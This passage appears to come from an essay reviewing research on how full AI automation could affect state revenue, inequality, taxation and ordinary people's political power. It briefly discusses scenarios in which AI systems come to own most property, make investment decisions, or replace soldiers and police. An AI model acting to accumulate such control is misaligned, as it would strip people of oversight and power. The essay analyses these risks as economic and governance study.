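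They suggest looking at where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich economies, in 2022. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. When other countries' revenue resembles that of these three, they write, the curse is taking hold. But Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from resources, and Norwegians are among the richest people in the world, while almost three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. A government's source of revenue is therefore a poor guide to how it treats people unless one also knows who can remove the government.

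Drago and Laine recognise this in principle. They say governments care about people because people bring in money and because they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting. But their prediction that states will cut public spending relies mostly on the first reason. In Oman, the threat to the ruler's power seems to have mattered more.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep the economy, the state and culture working for them. *Explicit* control means making deliberate choices, such as voting, buying one product rather than another or boycotting a company. *Implicit* control comes from being needed, as the bakery's employees are, and it works even if nobody campaigns for anything.

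Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They also expect explicit control to weaken once implicit control is gone. People without an income cannot influence companies by choosing what to buy, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' cooperation can more safely ignore their votes.

People might elect a government that protects their incomes, but companies can also use their money to influence politics and public opinion. A company that saves money by replacing workers can spend some of it on lobbying against rules that would slow the replacement, and on persuading the public to accept it. A government that depends on taxes from such companies has reason to go along. If AI also produces most of what people read and watch, they may find it harder to organise against the companies or the government. Each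 change makes the next one easier, and this can happen without any person or AI system planning it.

If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy things again, but this could add to the problem because they would depend on a government that did not need them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but control very little, rather like citizens of the Gulf monarchies. In the worst outcome, people can no longer afford necessities because machines make more profitable use of land and energy.

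The treatment of pensioners is some evidence that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. Few pensioners have jobs and none serve in the army, yet rich democracies on average spend more public money on pensions than on education. The evidence is imperfect, since workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one.

### How far AI income would resemble oil income

An oil field stays where it is, so a government can guard it with troops and raise the tax on it. An AI company can copy its software to another country, although it cannot quickly move a data centre or the power stations that supply it. Governments may therefore collect a smaller share of the income from AI than they do from oil.

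That might not help the public. Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to protect autocrats only once governments, rather than foreign companies, received most of the money. If AI companies kept most of the money from AI, governments would still need taxes, but they would have to bargain over them with a few companies instead of millions of workers. Countries without a major AI company could be worse off still, because they might lose the taxes on work without gaining much income to replace them.

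Competition could also make AI less like oil. Oil rents are large because cheap oil is scarce and exporters have often agreed to limit production. Several companies sell AI models that can do much the same work. If they keep competing, prices will fall towards the cost of running the models, and customers will get most of the benefit. The AI companies in Drago and Laine's forecast could not then collect rents from the whole economy. But competition would not make workers necessary again. More of the income would go to the owners of whatever stayed scarce, and Drago and Laine expect landlords and energy companies to do very well.

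Oil has, on average, done no harm to existing democracies, which is the most reassuring evidence. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, suggests that economic growth and governments' ability to respond may also soften the effects of AI in advanced democracies. But the oil democracies still needed their people as workers, taxpayers and conscripts. Norway's government would have had to defy them to keep the oil money for a small elite. Nobody has seen whether a democracy can survive when its people have none of those roles and only their votes. Oil-rich governments also need human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, while AI might replace them.

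The evidence from oil is therefore more worrying for people who already live under autocrats. Income from AI could help those rulers survive the next wave of democratisation, as oil income has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out conflict. In them, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the Swing riots. People who lose their jobs to AI may be better at organising, since many are highly skilled professionals. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the United States, China and the European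 Union have such different laws and institutions.

He adds that people may react to powerful AI before it exists. He calls a large enough reaction a *social singularity*, by analogy with the technological singularity, the point at which some people expect AI progress to transform the world. A forecast that AI will make people powerless could prove false because people believed it and stopped or redirected the technology. The opposite can happen with a rumour that a bank is about to fail, which can cause the failure by making depositors rush to withdraw their money.

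Kulveit and colleagues could reply that they do discuss protest, and expect AI surveillance and policing to let a government stop unrest before it has any effect. Jedlička thinks they treat this too briefly, but concedes that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues could add that a country which restrained AI in response to protests might fall behind rivals that did not. They describe where present incentives lead if nobody changes them, so organised resistance is partly what they are asking for.

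The best defense of the forecast is that strikes work only while workers are hard to replace. Jedlička's examples of resistance already under way include the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who stayed out for 148 days and won limits on the use of AI. But the studios settled because they still needed writers.

Jedlička is probably right that the change won't be smooth. But resistance is most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still need many of the protesters. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and by then the protesters might have little work left to withhold.

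## Who owns, who buys and who is taxed when wages no longer spread income

Protesters with no work left to withhold would still need an income, which most people now get from wages. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out that wages spread income fairly widely because everyone has exactly one brain. A person can own any number of machines, such as ovens. In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel ask what would happen to inequality if nearly all income came from owning things.

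### From wages to shareholdings

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. It equals half the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by the average amount per person. American income before redistribution has a Gini of 0.42, so the incomes of two random Americans differ on average by 84 percent of the average income. The Gini is 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies.

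| American households, by wealth | Share of public stock they own (2023) |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

If the labour share fell to zero and everyone owned the same mixture of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth, with a Gini of about 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. But people own different assets. About half the wealth of poorer Americans is in property, mostly their own homes. Company shares would gain much more value than a modest house near Kansas City, which contributes nothing to making chips or robots. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, or owe more than they own.

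### Why the gap could keep growing

Inequality would settle at some high level if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. But as Piketty argued, the rich tend to save a larger share and earn higher returns. He found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

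Two families with invented figures show how this compounds over 30 years:

| | Rich family | Ordinary family |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 100 | 1 |
| Yearly return | 12% | 10% |
| Share of the return they save | 80% | 40% |
| Yearly growth of their capital | 9.6% | 4% |
| Capital after 30 years | 1,564 | 3.2 |

The rich family starts with 100 times as much wealth as the ordinary one and ends with about 480 times as much. Rising wages and falling returns would have narrowed this gap in the past, but not under full automation.

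Private companies could widen the difference in returns between large and small investors. In the United States, their share of corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and many young AI companies are private. Small investors cannot easily judge a company whose main asset is secret technology, while large investors can pay experts to examine it. Ordinary savers get some exposure to private AI companies through public companies such as Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. New fortunes made by founders have also helped to change the ranking of the wealthy, but Trammell and Patel expect that to stop once software that somebody owns does the work of entrepreneurs.

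Poor countries would face a similar problem. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers and little equipment, so an imported machine could add a lot to output. If machines can run themselves, a machine adds about as much in a rich country as in a poor one, and investors have no special reason to send it to the poor one. A country with a fifth of a rich country's capital per person would then tend to stay at a fifth of its income per person. Selling minerals would not close the gap, because natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

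### How much of this needs the labour share to reach zero

Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income may rise a long way, but thinks people too readily assume it will reach 100 percent. AI hardware quickly becomes obsolete. If a chip loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a return of at least 3 percent, a £100 chip has to earn £33 a year. For capital to outgrow wages without limit, each new chip must earn at least that much, however many already exist. If a new chip would earn less than £33, owners stop adding chips, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

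That correction to the limiting case is fair, but it does not reduce inequality much. Suppose capital receives 80 percent of income with a Gini of 0.9, and wages have a Gini of 0.4. If the people with the most capital also have the highest wages, the overall Gini is 0.8, still far above South Africa's. Obsolescence is also partly good for investors, since last year's chip has lost its value because a better one is available.

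In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the conclusion "basic math" if one grants the premises, but he rejects them. He sees no reason to expect people to keep owning the capital, or courts to keep enforcing their claims, once AI systems make better decisions than people do. If AIs can own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it. Jan Kulveit makes the same objection in a comment on the essay. Trammell and Patel explore what follows if human ownership survives, so the objection limits where their results apply but does not refute them.

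Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would matter much in a world that rich. He would happily accept a thousand times what he has now, and no ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. The table partly supports him, since the ordinary family's capital triples. Supporting people with no capital would take only a small share of output. If output grew tenfold, a tax of 6 percent of it, shared equally, would provide as much per person as all wages do today, assuming wages are now 60 percent of output.

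The case for ignoring relative wealth has two weaknesses. First, if rich people want the same land and energy as everyone else, as in Barnett's model, they can outbid poorer people, and a growing gap can then make poorer people worse off in absolute terms. Second, wealth buys political influence, which Mowshowitz considers the good argument against inequality. A government has to levy that 6 percent tax every year, and the richest people, who would lose the most from it, could also spend the most on stopping it.

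### Do owners need workers as customers?

Henry Ford's often-cited pay rise is weak evidence for the common objection that owners would ruin themselves because nobody could buy what their machines made. In 1914 Ford roughly doubled his workers' pay to five dollars a day, supposedly so that they could afford his cars. But he had about 14,000 workers and made more than 200,000 cars a year, so they could only have been a small part of his market. He had a better reason to raise their pay, because they kept quitting.

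*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models the reply. Suppose ten equal firms sell to one another's workers, and their goods cost almost nothing extra to make. One firm replaces a £30,000 worker with a £20,000 machine and saves £10,000. The worker used to spend £15,000 on the ten firms' goods, but her former employer loses only a tenth of that, £1,500, so it still gains about £8,500. The other nine firms lose £13,500 in sales. Together the ten firms are about £5,000 worse off, yet each has the same reason to replace another worker.

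But the maker of the machine now receives £20,000 of the £30,000, and the employer keeps the rest. The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the ten firms' goods and that income from capital does not return to the economy as demand. Extensions relax these assumptions. How much demand is lost depends on what owners do with their money, so assuming that none of it returns as demand is a poor way to start finding out whether owners need workers as customers.

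*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which people buy goods in order of need, one of each, until their money runs out. Anyone can make a good by hand, but each good has one owner who can mass-produce it more cheaply. Mass production requires a fixed number of skilled staff, so it is profitable only if enough people buy the good.

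Suppose every good sells for £1 and costs 50p to mass-produce. Everyone earns £10 from simple work, and skilled people earn another £10. Unskilled people buy the first ten goods and skilled people buy the first twenty. Then AI replaces the skilled staff, and everyone is left with £10. The makers of goods eleven to twenty lose their mass market. The makers of the first ten goods keep all their customers and no longer pay skilled staff, so they are better off.

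Some owners therefore do lose. They might want the government to tax profits and give everyone a basic income. With half of all profits going to the public, the example works out as follows:

| | No redistribution | Half of profits taxed |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to each person | £0 | £3.33 |
| Goods each person buys | 10 | 13.3 |
| Profit per customer before tax | £5 | £6.67 |
| Profit per customer after tax | £5 | £3.33 |

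The payments create customers, and profits before tax rise by a third, but owners as a group are paying for their own sales. For each pound they hand over, they get back a pound of sales and spend 50p making the goods, so they lose 50p. Saint-Paul proves that owners' total profits are highest with AI and no redistribution, even though fewer goods have a mass market.

Which owners set policy depends on how they influence the government. If a maker of luxuries decides policy, he will choose a basic income high enough for people to buy his product, or block AI if the government cannot collect enough tax to pay for that income. If owners bid for policy, the makers of necessities bid the most and there is no redistribution. They would block AI only if they expected it to bring high taxes.

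Owners in this model spread their spending over so many goods that it never supports mass production of any of them. In reality they could buy large amounts of a few things, above all more machines. An economy can grow for a long time by making chips, power stations and robots that are used to make more chips, power stations and robots. The owners of such an economy need one another as customers, but they need workers only if they sell what workers buy.

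So owners as a class do not need workers as customers, but many individual owners do. The bakery would close if nobody in town had an income, whatever happened to the national economy. A rapid fall in wages could also cause a deep slump if owners held on to their money instead of spending or investing it. A government would then have good reason to give people cash, but only until owners' spending had caught up.

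### What a government could still tax

Governments that wanted to support people would first have to replace the taxes they now collect on wages. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate the most that taxes on work could raise, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is the labour share. The other term, ε (epsilon), measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. With ε at 0.5:

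| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

American governments collect about 25 percent of the country's output in taxes. If workers' pay fell to 30 percent of output, governments would have to take more than four-fifths of it to raise the same amount from taxes on work alone.

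Korinek and Lockwood would turn first to taxes on consumption, which have the advantage of not distorting the choice between spending and saving. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) Suppose someone can spend £100 now or save it at 10 percent and spend £110 next year. A 50 percent tax on purchases cuts what she can buy to £67 now or £73 next year, so waiting still gets her 10 percent more. If the government instead takes half of her interest, waiting gets her only 5 percent more, and she may not bother. A consumption tax would have to be about 37.5 percent to replace every American tax. Many countries already have a value-added tax that they could raise.

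This works less well on people who hardly consume. The rich family in the earlier table spends only a fifth of its return. It pays no tax on the rest until it spends it, and meanwhile it keeps control of its companies. Korinek and Lockwood think that the AI industry might eventually reinvest nearly everything, either because its few owners have all they want or because AI systems make the decisions. Governments would then have to tax the capital itself. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where cutting more now leaves less to cut later. In their simplest case, the best annual tax rate on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. Another standard assumption about people's preferences raises it to 11 percent. Their model has a single representative person, so it can't show who would receive the revenue, and they assume that the owner of all the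 capital would pay the tax.

Economists disagree about taxing AI more directly, for example with a charge on each *token*, the unit of text that a language model processes. *Position* (2026) supports such a tax as a way of taxing consumption. Korinek and Lockwood would apply it only to final consumers, since charging businesses would discourage useful investment. Growiec and colleagues expect the tax to become less important because software, unlike chips and robots, is easy to copy. As software gets cheaper, a growing share of the income goes to whoever owns the hardware.

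### Who pays a tax on capital

While machines still need workers, a tax on capital can hurt the workers it is supposed to help. Suppose capital receives 40 percent of income, the elasticity of substitution is 1, and savers require a return of 5 percent a year after tax. If the government takes a fifth of the return, machines have to earn 6.25 percent before tax, so owners let the stock shrink until machines are scarce enough to earn that. Ignoring depreciation, the stock falls by 31 percent and output falls from 100 to 86. Wages fall from 60 to 51.7. Even if workers receive all 6.9 of the tax revenue, they have only 58.6.

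This is Albrecht's main objection to Trammell and Patel's proposal for a high and progressive tax on capital. The objection assumes that savers will refuse to accept less than 5 percent, which is a common assumption about the very long run but doubtful for the next decade. It also assumes that workers need machines, whereas in Restrepo's model a smaller stock of compute would not lower the wage.

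Under full automation, taxing the return on capital slows growth. If capital earns 20 percent a year and owners reinvest everything, their capital grows 6.2-fold in ten years. If the government takes half of the return and people spend it, the capital grows only 2.6-fold. People without capital would probably still prefer the tax, because without it they would get none of the return.

A more practical obstacle is that capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, and from then on he invests all his returns in the other. At a return of 5 percent, the low-tax country has twice as much of his capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. At 100 percent, which is conceivable if robots build robot factories, this takes about seven months. Factories that need no workers could also be built almost anywhere, including on the open sea.

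The usual answer to capital moving abroad to avoid tax is for countries to agree on a common tax. Countries have sometimes put pressure on tax havens. In 2010, for example, the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent charge unless they reported their American customers. Such pressure can work today because tax havens have small populations and therefore small economies. But Trammell and Patel point out that under full automation, the country that attracted the most capital could outgrow all the others and then have little to fear from their sanctions. People could also respond to a common tax by saving less.

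Land cannot move, and taxing it does not reduce its supply. But a tax on natural resources cannot raise more than those resources earn, which is about 5 percent of income. Taxing urban land as well raises that limit, though part of urban land's value comes from being near other people's jobs.

Taxes on inheritance may discourage saving less than other taxes on capital because, by one estimate, about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. These taxes would also matter more than they do now. Young people now use their wages to buy assets from older people. Without wages, children would have only what their parents or the government gave them, and a family that spent its fortune could not earn another. Mowshowitz objects that with such advanced technology, the very rich might not die.

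Governments have created new taxes before when their economies changed. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) cites the modern income tax of the early 20th century and the later spread of value-added tax, and notes that governments sometimes responded late. The governments that made those changes still depended on their people as workers and soldiers.

### Giving everyone a share

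Instead of taxing owners every year, a government could make everyone an owner. It might buy shares through a public fund and pay out the dividends, or give each person their own shares, which economists call *universal basic capital*. Either would act as a kind of insurance, because the shares would pay a lot if AI replaced workers. If AI fell short of expectations, the shares would pay little, but people would still have their wages.

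The necessary scale is easy to calculate. Suppose all income comes from capital, with a Gini of 0.9, and the public receives an equal share of some part of it:

| Part of all capital income shared equally | Gini coefficient of income |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 53% | 0.42 (as in the United States now) |
| 80% | 0.18 |

The same figures apply whether the money comes from a public fund or from a tax that owners cannot escape. To keep income as equal as income before redistribution is today, the public would need more than half of the world's capital income, or more than half of a single country's if that country acted alone. Preventing poverty would take a far smaller share.

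A fund can pay much less for shares if it buys them before they become valuable. But many AI companies do not sell shares to the public. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes, which would create public ownership in companies that make generative AI. Another proposal would base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so a company could not lower its contribution by moving its headquarters abroad.

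A different weakness of individual holdings is that poor people may sell them. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for cash, and by the end of the decade a few men controlled much of the country's industry, though rigged auctions also contributed. Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate the holdings. People who urgently need money would dislike that rule, and politicians would face pressure to relax it.

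A public fund would give the government an income much like an oil state's, which it could decide to keep rather than distribute. Holdings in each person's name would be harder to take away, because the government would have to cancel millions of legal claims in the open. For people in poor countries, shares in foreign AI companies could partly replace catch-up growth, as long as foreign courts continued to protect their ownership.

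### Steering technology towards workers

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) would rather keep workers valuable in the first place. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that companies invest too little in AI that extends what people can do. They blame misaligned incentives, habits left over from earlier choices and a widespread belief in automation for its own sake. Their nine policy directions include investment in health care and education, changes to the tax code, stricter competition policy and legal protection for workers' expertise.

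They divide new technology into five kinds and consider only one clearly good for workers, the kind that creates new tasks for people. The others can help or hurt workers, or replace them outright. For example, a program that lets a nurse make diagnoses that once needed a doctor helps the nurse but makes the doctor's training less valuable. The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, replied that after reading the paper he still did not know what "pro-worker AI" meant. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) adds that a technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that nobody in Washington can plan.

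Despite these difficulties, governments could change incentives without classifying every program. They could stop taxing the employment of people more heavily than the purchase of machines that replace them. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start considering a move to manual jobs, which in its model is a sign that AI has lowered the rewards of cognitive work.

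Steering gets harder the more AI can do. Suppose a machine could do a job for £20,000 a year, and policy keeps a person in that job at £30,000, rising 3 percent a year. Replacing her would save £10,000 a year now and about £34,000 a year after 20 years. Trammell and Patel use this kind of reasoning to argue that steering cannot work forever, because the better it protects wages, the more anyone could gain by getting around it. Every major economy would have to resist doing so. Korinek and Lockwood likewise expect steering to stop working once machines have greatly reduced the value of labour. Until then, it could keep people hard to replace for longer, which would be useful if they used the time to acquire shares and legal protections.

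### Votes and threats

All these policies need a government willing to carry them out. Trammell and Patel think democracies would find redistribution easier after full automation, because they would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work, and because most people think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. Mowshowitz answers that if voters have no economic or military power, any redistribution is charity. Votes and shares could protect each other for a while, since voters can defend a public fund and income from shares helps people organise. That is a reason to distribute the shares while governments still need their people.

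Trammell and Patel also suggest a source of power that requires neither work nor votes. People can have power because they are "necessary for production" or "sufficient for destruction", and automation removes only the first source. New technology may strengthen the second by helping ordinary people make biological weapons. At present, a worker who threatened to release a virus unless rich people paid him $100,000 a year would go to prison, but Trammell and Patel regard that as a political choice. They hope some milder arrangement could give everyone enough power to demand a say but not enough to ruin the world. They compare this to people having to go to the gym once work stopped keeping them fit.

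The comparison is too reassuring because, as Kulveit argues, a virus kills people and leaves machines running, so it threatens a government less as machines take over its work. A government that felt threatened would also have a reason to want fewer people, or to control them closely. In Emerson's terms, the other side has a reason to keep you around if it needs you, but a reason to disarm you if you are dangerous.

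A threat of this kind is also a poor substitute for a strike. A strike needs many people to agree, and it ends when most of them are satisfied. If any one person can release a virus, the threat remains even when nearly everyone is satisfied, and the victims would include the people he was bargaining for.

Disruption on a smaller scale has sometimes worked. In September 2000 a few thousand British farmers and lorry drivers blockaded oil refineries and depots in protest at fuel taxes. Thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel within a week, and two months later the government froze the tax. The protesters did not work at the refineries, so they could not strike there, but the blockade still depended on workers. It held largely because the tanker drivers did not make deliveries, some out of sympathy and some because they said they feared for their safety. If the tankers had been driverless,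 the government would only have had to clear the road.
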